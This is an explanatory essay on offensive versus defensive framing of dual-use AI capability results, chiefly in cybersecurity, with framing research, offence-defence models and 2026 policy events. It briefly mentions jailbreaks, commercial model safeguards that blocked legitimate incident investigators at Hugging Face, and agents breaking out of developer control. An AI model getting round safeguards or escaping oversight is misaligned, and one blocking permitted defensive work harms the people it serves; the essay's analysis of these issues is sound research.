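# Offensive and defensive framing of dual-use AI results and its effect on policy

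## What it means to frame a capability result

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves both protection and harm. A common example in artificial intelligence (AI) is finding flaws in software, since a maintainer can repair a known flaw and an intruder can use it to break in. When a company or a government institute tests an AI model for such an ability and publishes the result, it has to decide which use to put first. Offensive framing presents the result mainly as help to attackers, and defensive framing presents it mainly as help to defenders. Both can be accurate. It is hard to establish whether the choice changes what governments do, partly because so much else tends to change at the same time.

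The term "dual-use" predates AI and has more than one meaning. In export control, the laws that limit what people may give to foreign persons or countries, it usually means fit for both civilian and military use. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the Centre for Future Generations, takes that sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export agreement that 42 countries recognise. The brief also notes a broader American usage in pathogen research, which covers work that might affect public health, crops, the environment or national security. Governments have not agreed on whether to apply the term to AI. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied it to powerful general-purpose models, while the EU AI Act does not. The broader sense suits test results better, because the distinction between civilian and military use does not separate a hospital's security team from a criminal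 gang.

A capability result is a published finding about what an AI model can do, usually from a test. Many appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm, make test scores harder to interpret. A test with the safeguards switched off measures capabilities that the public may never be able to use unless someone finds a jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards.

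A score also means little until someone compares it with what people could do anyway. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. That definition is neutral, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents inconsistent use of the term. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, whereas the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied uplift studies to what bad actors could do. Anthropic's usage also leans towards weapons risks, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between one model version and the next. The word itself can therefore affect how a result is read. A reader who knows "uplift" from British government papers will probably take it as bad news before reaching any number.

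The last term, policy response, means an act of government that follows a result, such as a rule, an order, a licence, guidance, funding or a decision not to act. Measures that developers adopt voluntarily are not policy responses, even when capability results prompt them. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. When the evidence is this thin, its framing may well influence governments more than it otherwise would.

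### Two kinds of framing

Researchers use "framing" to mean two different things. Equivalence framing states the same fact in logically equivalent ways, such as saying that a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests or that it lets 10% through. Emphasis framing stresses some true aspects of a matter over others.

The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72% chose A. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody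 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would; 78% chose D. A and C are the same programme, as are B and D, and all four save 200 people on average. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved reduced support for the certain option from 72% to 22%.

Their explanation was prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so people choose the sure gain. But 400 deaths also feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid the sure loss. The wording changes the choice because people compare the outcome with everyone dying when they read "saved" and with everyone living when they read "die".

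The effect has replicated, though at a smaller size. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) cites a joint replication by 36 teams that found an effect 53% to 67% as large as the original. Gaines also rewrote the problem around COVID-19 restrictions and gave it to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. The two wordings produced a gap of about five percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications from that year found a clear effect, so the rewritten question may partly explain the different result.

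Alarm is also different from support for a policy. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman's *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* surveyed 3,510 US adults in January 2020. Some respondents read that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital for adequate emergency care, and others read that 80% live close enough. The survey used similar pairs of statements about school completion, drinking water and fish contaminated by debris. Across the four topics, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the priority people wanted government to give the problem by 0.28. Separate groups read about a programme to improve matters, also described in positive or negative terms, and the wording made no detectable difference to their support. Anyone who expects alarming descriptions to lead to regulation therefore has to explain how concern about a problem becomes support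 for a policy.

The usual starting point for emphasis framing is *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which defines framing as a way to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) so as to promote a certain interpretation. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. What the writer omits can matter as much as what they include. One of Entman's examples is an American survey on AIDS. When the question stressed civil liberties, a majority supported the rights of people with the disease; when it stressed public health, a majority supported mandatory testing. The two versions of the question are not restatements of each other, unlike "200 saved" and "400 die".

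### An invented example

Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in some software and have a model look for them. The model finds 40 and writes a working attack for 10 of those, meaning code that uses the flaw to break in. The test and the following three ways of reporting it are invented.

| Framing | Invented wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | An AI model found security flaws on its own and wrote working attacks for 10 of them. | The 60 flaws it missed, the 30 it found without producing an attack, and the value of the findings to people who repair software |
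| Defensive | An AI model found 40 of 100 hidden flaws, which would let maintainers repair them before intruders arrive. | The 10 working attacks, and the time that passes before users install a repair |
| Two-sided | An AI model found 40 of 100 planted flaws and missed 60. It wrote working attacks for 10 of the 40. Maintainers could use the findings for repairs and intruders could use them for break-ins. | The score of existing tools on the same flaws, the number of false alarms, whether safeguards were on, and who can use the model |

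All three versions have the gaps shown in the last row, and these gaps matter a good deal. The model adds little to anyone's search if a free scanner already finds 38 of the same 40 flaws, but it adds a lot if the best existing tool finds five. A two-sided report can still leave a minister unable to tell which is the case. Giving each use one sentence also doesn't show that the two are equally likely or equally large. Researchers who work on the offence-defence balance study which side gains more in practice, and the wording of a press release cannot settle that question.

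The example allows some equivalence framing, since "found 40" and "missed 60" are the same fact. The choice of denominator can have a similar effect, because the model wrote attacks for a quarter of the flaws it found, or a tenth of the flaws in the test. But the offensive and defensive versions differ mainly through emphasis framing. A reader can work out from "found 40 of 100" that the model missed 60, but not that it wrote 10 attacks. The two versions also suggest different remedies. Restricting the model looks sensible if the problem is a machine that writes attacks, but a government that sees the problem as unrepaired software might prefer to pay for repairs or give more maintainers access to the model.

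Emphasis frames also account for about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication, according to *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025). The boundary between the two types is not perfectly sharp, because even a logically identical restatement can convey extra information. Someone who says that a third of voters oppose a plan, rather than that two-thirds support it, probably hints at their own view of it.

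Some scholars would rather not call emphasis "framing". Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, consider Entman's definition too loose to be useful. They argue that emphasis changes what information an audience gets as well as how that information is presented, so any effect may be ordinary persuasion by a stronger message. This seems right about offensive and defensive reports. An official who drafts a licensing rule after reading only about working attacks may be reasoning well from incomplete facts. Calmer adjectives would not help that official much, but learning about the other 30 flaws and the scanner's score might.

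### What would count as an effect of the wording

The causal question is whether a government that received the same result in the same circumstances would have acted differently had the report used the other framing. Let x stand for the circumstances, meaning everything except the framing, and let P be the policy response. The effect of the framing is then

P(offensive, x) − P(defensive, x)

with the same x in both terms. For any real announcement only one of the two terms ever happens. The obvious substitute is to compare two announcements, but then x changes as well, and several parts of it could produce a different response without any help from the wording:

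- the capability itself, since a developer may describe a model as dangerous because it is;
- access, because a model that anyone can download poses a different problem from one under trusted access, where only vetted users, usually defenders, can work with it;
- the messenger, who may be a company with a product to sell, an intelligence agency or an academic critic;
- the timing, for instance just after a large cyberattack or in the middle of a crowded legislative session;
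- the politics, including elections, lobbying and rivalry between states.

The first two are easy to confuse. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard AI systems as largely neutral between attack and protection. They distinguish a system's raw capability from who can use it, how it spreads, how easily people can modify it, what safeguards it has and the society around it. A change in any of these other factors can alter the risk without changing the test score. When companies added safeguards in 2025, their test results and the cautious phrase "could not rule out" appeared together, so the sequence of events does not show which of them influenced anybody.

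No single kind of evidence fixes all five. A theoretical argument can hold everything constant by assumption, which is enough to show that wording could matter but not how often it does. Randomised trials of AI access, the subject of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, compare people who have the model with people who do not. They can establish what people are able to do with the model, at least for one model, one task and one group of users, but they do not vary the wording of the result.

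Experiments that randomise the wording do better on the causal question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their politics and everything else they bring, and the experimenter can keep the result, the messenger and the date the same. But the wording can also change what readers assume about things the text does not mention, a problem that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) set out formally in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Respondents who read that a country is "a democracy", for example, also change their guesses about where it is. Similarly, someone who reads about working attacks might infer that the model is stronger, that anyone can get it, or that its safeguards failed. The experiment still correctly measures the effect of replacing one text with the other, but unless the two groups hold the same background beliefs, it cannot show whether that effect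 came from the emphasis on attack or from those inferences. Stating the access rules and safeguards in both versions should help, but Dafoe and colleagues found that such details even out beliefs only about the things stated and their close correlates, and that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not work.

Experiments with officials are closer to real policymaking than experiments with members of the public, who do not write regulations. But an official answering a questionnaire does so without the lawyers, budget fights and colleagues involved in a real decision.

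Histories of encryption, hacking tools and pathogen research cover real decisions with real consequences. But the technology, the people describing it and the governments in power all change over years or decades, so historians can only argue about which change mattered. Comparing two similar AI models from the same few months narrows the possible explanations, because capability and timing are roughly the same, though who has access to the models and who describes them may still differ. When people describe the same finding in opposite ways, the capability is identical, but the descriptions usually come from different speakers, and a government may be responding to the speaker rather than to the description.

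## Whether a capability is offensive or defensive in fact

An offensive label is accurate if a capability helps attackers more than defenders. The capability may have few protective uses. More often, both sides can use it but attackers benefit more, perhaps because they can act on a discovery the same day. A model test provides some evidence about the capability but very little about who can act on it faster. In cybersecurity, intruders and defenders do much of the same work, so a test often can't establish whether an offensive label is accurate.

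| Skill | Use in an attack | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a network from outside | Choosing a target and a way in | Noticing exposed systems before an intruder does |
| Finding flaws in software | Breaking in | Repairing the flaws |
| Writing security software | Malware and intrusion tools | Scanners and automatic monitoring |
| Knowing what traces an intruder leaves | Hiding them | Detecting and investigating a break-in |

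Offensive and defensive work overlap most in finding flaws. In a penetration test, a company pays someone to break into its systems, and the tester follows the same steps as a real intruder but then writes a report instead of stealing anything. Hiding an intrusion and detecting one overlap much less. Knowing how intruders hide helps the people looking for them, but a model that only wipes its traces from a victim's records would be hard to present as a defensive tool.

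Diplomats had a similar argument about weapons at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that practical people could recognise clear cases of each even without a sharp line between them. Simon's answer seems right for AI as well, though flaw-finding is not a clear case.

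### How the balance changes with investment

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the idea in 1978 into how much spending on attack achieves compared with spending on defence, and how much a side gains by moving first. Jervis also argued that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike early. Most later writers kept the spending part and expressed it as a ratio. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

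Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a single ratio may not hold at every level of spending. If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, an invader can go around it. If both sides double their budgets, the country can finish the wall, and the invader may fail even with an army twice the size. Their historical example is France's Maginot Line, which left the Belgian border open, probably in part because of the cost. They use the term OD-scaling for the general pattern in which growing investment by both sides benefits the attacker at first and the defender later.

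They find the same pattern in software. Their model counts zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker and the defender each search at random, with efforts A and D measured in expected discoveries. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N

The average number of zero-days the attacker holds is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

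In this model, a better search tool has the same effect as more effort by both sides. By itself, this effect helps attackers at first, and helps defenders only once the tools find most of the flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggested that attackers and defenders using automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do. That would favour defenders, since a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero-day. Since the first effect can help attackers while the second helps defenders, they judged the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly win in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

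Defenders may never get that far. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) describes the supply of flaws in complex software as effectively inexhaustible under current development methods. If so, N is enormous, and both sides could stay for many years in the range where more searching helps attackers.

### A race with a patching delay

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. They stop counting a flaw as soon as the defender finds it, but users remain exposed until someone has written a patch and they have installed it. A simple race with invented numbers shows how much this delay can matter.

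Suppose a program has one flaw. Attackers find it at a rate of a per day and defenders at a rate of d per day. Once the defenders have found it, a patch takes L days to reach users. Attackers get through if they find the flaw before the patch is in place. To stop them, the defenders have to find it first, which has a probability of d/(a + d), and the attackers then have to miss it for the whole of the patching period, which has a probability of e^(−aL). So the chance that attackers get through is

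1 − [d/(a + d)] · e^(−aL)

| Situation | a | d | L | Chance that attackers get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.02 | 30 days | 51% |
| Everyone searches ten times faster | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30 days | 97% |
| Everyone searches ten times faster and patches arrive ten times sooner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 days | 51% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.01 | 0.2 | 30 days | 29% |

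Speeding up both sides equally doesn't change who is likely to find the flaw first, so defenders still find it first two times in three. But patching still takes 30 days, and attackers who search ten times faster nearly always find the flaw in that time. Even if defenders found every flaw instantly, attackers would find it before it was patched 95% of the time. Cutting the patching period to three days would exactly cancel the effect of the faster search.

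In this example, a model with the same test score could therefore be offensive, neutral or defensive. It helps attackers if everyone has it and patches still take a month. It favors neither side if patching speeds up as much as searching does, and it helps defenders if only they can use it. Someone who calls the model offensive is also implicitly making a claim about patching and access.

The race assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently and at constant rates, that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, and that every user installs the patch on the same day. None of these assumptions is quite true. Releasing a patch shows attackers where to look, so their rate of discovery probably rises just when the delay matters most, and some users take months to install it. But many flaws are too difficult to exploit or not worth the trouble. Discoveries may also stop being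 independent if both sides use the same model. That helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's count, but it would help less here, because an attacker who finds the flaw a week after the defender still has three weeks to use it.

In biology the delay is usually much longer. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally quick. With the slow search rates from the starting point and a delay of 300 days, attackers again have a 97% chance of winning the race. The comparison is loose, since a new pathogen isn't a flaw that people can find and fix in advance, and cleaner indoor air protects against germs nobody has identified yet. But where protection depends on designing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a medicine, wide access to a new capability gives attackers a longer head start than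 in software.

Whether an AI system favours attack or defence can depend as much on the field as on the model. Corsi and colleagues argue that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Even a narrow system can have both uses. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and could help people discover treatments or design harmful agents.

### Who gains from AI in cybersecurity

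Experts disagree about which side AI helps more in cybersecurity, although part of the disagreement is about timing. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers gain more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasons, which would apply even if AI were equally good at attack and defence. An attack gives an automated tool a clear sign of success, because the break-in either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defensive work often gives no such sign. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

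The NCSC still sees a role for AI in defence. It is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces a blog post that the institute and the NCSC worked on together about using AI to harden systems and detect threats. Chismon claimed that defenders can't yet rely on agents that act by themselves, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on the problem.

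The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation in the United States, reaches a similar conclusion about the near term. Its contributors expected AI to speed up attackers' work, including scouting, finding flaws and deception. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches are harder to speed up, because they involve several teams and mistakes have serious consequences. In the terms of the race, a rises sooner than L falls. The contributors thought AI could favour defenders over the longer term, provided investment and coordination continue.

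Withers, writing a year before Chismon, thought AI tended to help defenders more than attackers. It lets them watch large networks continuously and respond at the speed of an automated attack. Defenders can also pool their data and tools openly, which criminals find harder. But Withers identified three developments that could reverse this advantage.

Withers's first concern was the cost of running the best models. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would have to spend $5 million to check them all, while an intruder could search only a handful. Older automated tools cost almost nothing to run once built, so defenders could use them everywhere. Withers also worried about AI that carries out an entire attack without human help, since sophisticated operations have so far needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. The third concern was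 that unreliability harms attackers less than defenders, because attackers can tolerate failures and collateral damage. Chismon's argument about live systems is similar to this third concern.

Withers gave these dangers more space than the benefits, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger" but because a shift towards attackers would be so destabilising. This is emphasis framing, and a reader who missed the stated reason could easily conclude that Withers expected attackers to win.

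Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, expects defenders to gain more than attackers, according to a 2026 opinion article by Brian Williamson for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Williamson quotes her observation that exploiting a network and defending it begin with exactly the same steps. That is a good reason to call the capability dual-use, but it doesn't show that defenders will gain more, and Williamson gives no further argument from her for that claim.

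Other assessments do not find that AI favours one side overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have many different goals and can pursue them in many ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists structural advantages for both sides. The attackers' list includes the common claim that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and the defenders' list includes the fact that an attacker must get through every layer of defence.

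Those layers also matter for the race, because an attack usually takes more than exploiting one flaw. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that AI companies could monitor what their agents do, limit their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour. Hartman was talking about agents that break out of their developers' control, but ordinary networks use similar measures, which can contain an intruder who has already got in through an unpatched flaw.

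Chismon and the National Academies probably have the stronger case about the near term, because they explain why attackers can use the same model sooner than defenders can. The case for defenders depends more on things that haven't happened yet, such as reliable defensive agents and much faster patching. But none of these sources measures how much attackers' or defenders' results have changed, so the observations from 2026 deserve some weight.

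### What happened during 2026

In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning issued on 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) predicted that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence within months. They urged leaders to install patches faster, expose fewer systems to the internet, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. They also recommended using AI tools for defence. They acknowledged that the practical steps were not new, only more urgent. Most of those steps would have made sense whether AI was going to help attackers or defenders more.

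The first visible change was faster patching. By late September, according to Martin, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the warning, without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation, though Horne warned that one might come.

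These figures fit more than one explanation. Defenders may be working through a finite stock of old flaws, as they do on the favourable side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Or the flaws may be as plentiful as Withers suggests, in which case next year's search will find just as many. A count of patches doesn't show which explanation is right or how many users have installed the patches.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed.

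The two November statements do not fit together perfectly, since the later one dates the rise to before the earlier one was made. They probably refer to different things. Experts had been looking for more exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, whereas the attacks in the later report used old weaknesses that organisations had failed to deal with. In the race, these are the cases where L is very long. Incident reports may also have taken some weeks to reach the agency. And attacks overall may have risen less than AI-assisted attacks, because some criminals will have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

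Still, the November report is the most direct evidence here that attackers were benefiting in practice. The tools it describes are also hard to label as offensive or defensive, because criminals used frameworks that developers had designed for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation for practice.

A week later, on 1 December, the agency used stronger language in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), published after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The title frames the capability as offensive, but the advice was largely about defence. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. In the race with the faster searchers, a six-hour patch would cut the attackers' chance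 from 97% to about 35%. It couldn't go much lower, because attackers would still find the flaw first a third of the time.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Safeguards can also affect who benefits from a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in. Its staff first tried to analyse a log of the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of attack code. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

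The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on the company's own machines. They used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours, when it would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, they did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

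A safeguard of this kind labels a request as offensive based on its text. An investigator examining evidence of an attack and an intruder carrying one out can submit the same code, so the text alone may not be enough to tell them apart. Hugging Face pointed out that its own staff were locked out, while no usage policy bound the attacker, whatever model the attacker had used.

The company said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before an incident occurs. In the CEPA article, Williamson argued more broadly that governments should avoid restrictions that could delay defenders' access to capable models, and should not discourage the use of open Chinese models.

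One incident is weak evidence for a policy that broad. Hugging Face could see that the safeguards had obstructed the investigation, but not how many attacks they had prevented elsewhere. The company also distributes open models, so it has an interest in their reputation, although its description of the problem is specific and plausible. A narrower remedy is trusted access, in which a provider relaxes the safeguards for investigators whose identity it has checked. The provider would have to check them in advance, because a company can't wait several days for approval during a break-in.

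## How a description could reach a regulation

When a test cannot show who will benefit from a capability, officials have more reason to rely on how the result is described. Political scientists have several accounts of how descriptions of a problem lead to government action, and four are useful here. They developed these accounts with issues such as pollution, nuclear power and war in mind, so applying them to AI test results takes some inference.

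### Who gets the blame

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in 1989 that people who want a government to act tell causal stories, which explain what caused a problem and who is at fault. If people see a problem as bad luck, the government has nobody to regulate. Once a campaigner persuades them that a particular group caused it, they can demand that the group stop, pay or change its methods. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) describes how studies shifted the blame for workplace injuries from workers to employers, and for road deaths from careless drivers to car manufacturers. In both cases, policy shifted in the same direction.

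Stone distinguished four kinds of cause, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A flood is an accidental cause, and a company that knowingly pollutes to save money is an intentional one. A cause is mechanical when a person or machine carries out somebody else's design, and inadvertent when people do harm they did not intend, often through carelessness.

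An offensive report on a flaw-finding model fits at least two of these stories. If criminals are the intentional cause, the remedy is policing. If the developer carelessly released a dangerous tool, the remedy is a licence or a compulsory test before release. The word "attack" doesn't settle which of them is to blame, so somebody still has to make that argument. A defensive report makes it easier to tell a different story of inadvertent harm, in which software makers sold faulty code and their customers failed to update it. The government might then make software companies liable. The same 40 flaws could therefore lead to rules for an AI company or for a software company.

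The choice of measurement can also affect who gets blamed. Cairney recounts Stone's example of American civil rights policy, which changed considerably when the test for racism moved from proof of intent to discriminate to statistics showing that chance could not explain who was selected. Similarly, counting working attacks draws attention to the model, while counting the days that known flaws stay unfixed draws it to whoever should have fixed them.

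### Which agency takes the matter up

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change suddenly. Governments can attend to only a few things at once, so they leave most issues to small groups of officials and outside specialists. Each group shares a policy image, or common understanding of what its issue is about. Outsiders have little reason to interfere while the issue looks dull or technical. If a rival image connects the issue to something outsiders care about, they take it to another venue, such as a different agency, a legislative committee or a court. The newcomers bring their own priorities and powers, which can change the image further.

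Their main example is American nuclear power. After the Second World War, its supporters associated it with lower bills, cleaner air and less dependence on foreign oil, and politicians left the details to the industry's experts, the Atomic Energy Commission and a few congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised concerns about safety. More committees became involved, and in the 1970s negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones. Some of the scientists' concerns were new information as well as a new emphasis, so we can't tell from this history how much effect the change in nuclear power's image had on its own.

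Smoking is a closer comparison to dual-use AI. According to Cairney, governments that see smoking as a health issue restrict tobacco, while those that see it as an economic issue support the industry. The two sides can agree on the facts, because tobacco can both cause disease and provide jobs.

On this account, a report framed as offensive should attract intelligence services, defence ministries and export-control offices, while one framed as defensive should attract industry ministries and the agencies that help organisations secure their networks. Each body then uses the powers it has. An export-control office can require a licence but cannot repair software, and a cyber agency can usually publish patching advice more easily than it can restrict a model.

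The division between these agencies is less clear in practice. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence service, yet its December 2026 warning contained mostly defensive advice under a title about offense. This suggests that the agency's usual work may matter more than the wording, at least once the agency has taken charge.

Early framing could also have effects that outlast the publicity. Governments create organisations when public interest is high, and the organisations survive after it fades. Cairney reports that the costs of nuclear power took about 20 years to become apparent, by which time the policy was hard to reverse. If an early report with an offensive framing leads a government to set up a licensing office, the government will probably not close it because of a more balanced report two years later.

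### When a threat justifies exceptional measures

In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed the theory of securitisation, in which an issue becomes a security issue when people successfully present it as one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the idea as a challenge to the view that security is objectively given. The process starts when someone with authority claims that something valued, such as a state, faces a threat to its survival. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the government can take measures it could not otherwise justify.

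*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) places issues on a scale according to how they are handled. At one end, specialists handle them by consensus and with little publicity. In the middle, politicians and the press argue over them openly. At the other end, governments treat them as urgent threats and may break ordinary rules to deal with them quickly.

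An offensive report should move an issue towards that last position, but only if it describes a large enough danger. "Wrote 10 working attacks" probably would not, but "could shut down the national grid" might. If it does, the likely results are secrecy, emergency orders and restrictions imposed without the usual consultation. A defensive report should keep the issue with specialists or in ordinary politics. Leaving it with specialists isn't neutral either, because presenting an issue as one that only experts can resolve makes political choices look like technical ones. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this "technification".

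Cybersecurity offers some evidence on how far this process goes. Buzan and his co-authors wrote in 1998 that the Pentagon's warnings about catastrophic hacking had not affected other security issues. Hansen and Nissenbaum replied in 2009 that cybersecurity had by then become a security issue in the full sense. They cited a presidential commission from 1996, an American national strategy from 2003, the subject's prominence in the Department of Homeland Security and a NATO-backed centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. A decade of talk about an "electronic Pearl Harbor" had produced fairly ordinary government offices and plans, none of which required anyone to suspend a rule.

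It is also hard to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, describes the original test as vague, since the claim only has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. One proposed solution is to treat a policy change as the sign of acceptance. But then researchers can't use acceptance to explain the change, because the two are the same observation.

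The review also distinguishes an audience's moral support from the formal permission a government needs. In 2003 Tony Blair did not have the British public's support for invading Iraq, but he did have Parliament's agreement. A report on AI that alarms millions of people might therefore affect policy less than one that persuades the minister or committee with the power to act.

### Timing and ready-made solutions

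In John Kingdon's 1984 theory of policy windows, a proposal's chances also depend on timing. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly separately: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have already worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A window opens when the three briefly come together, perhaps after a disaster or a change of government. Advocates who have a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem.

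Kingdon distinguished problems officials take seriously from those they are about to decide on, and argued that an issue becomes a problem for government only when people think something can and should be done about it. This could help explain why the negative wording in Sahn, Stoker and Lerman's survey raised concern without changing support for a programme.

Suppose a large cyberattack has just happened, and a legislature has two draft bills, one to license powerful models and one to pay for patching. A report published that week would help the first bill if its framing were offensive and the second if its framing were defensive. A year earlier, before either draft existed, either report might have led only to a hearing. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that wording matters most during short periods, and that it mainly helps officials choose among options others have already prepared.

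### The kind of response and the amount

Together, these theories suggest that describing a result as offensive should send it to security agencies and favour secrecy, licensing and limits on access. Describing it as defensive should send it to cyber and industry agencies and favour funding, patching and trusted access. Wording should have less influence on whether a government acts at all, because that depends heavily on available time, votes and open policy windows. *Lobbying and policy change*, a study of 98 issues, found that 60% of recent lobbying campaigns had failed to change policy despite millions of dollars of spending. A few sentences in a system card are therefore unlikely to make a government act, but they might affect which of several planned measures it chooses.

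For a response of kind k and a report with framing f, the prediction separates two probabilities:

P(k | f) = P(act | f) × P(k | act, f)

The first is the chance that the government acts, and the second is the chance that it chooses k if it acts. Framing should change the second more than the first. The invented figures below show an extreme case, in which framing has no effect on the first.

| Framing of 100 similar results | Government restricts access | Government supports defenders | Government does nothing |
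|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Defensive | 6 | 14 | 80 |

The government acts on 20 results under either framing, so a researcher who only counted responses would conclude that framing made no difference. Sorting the responses by kind would show that the offensive framing more than doubled the number of restrictions.

The prediction is weakest for the most alarming reports, because a government that believes a capability threatens the country's survival is more likely both to act and to choose restrictions.

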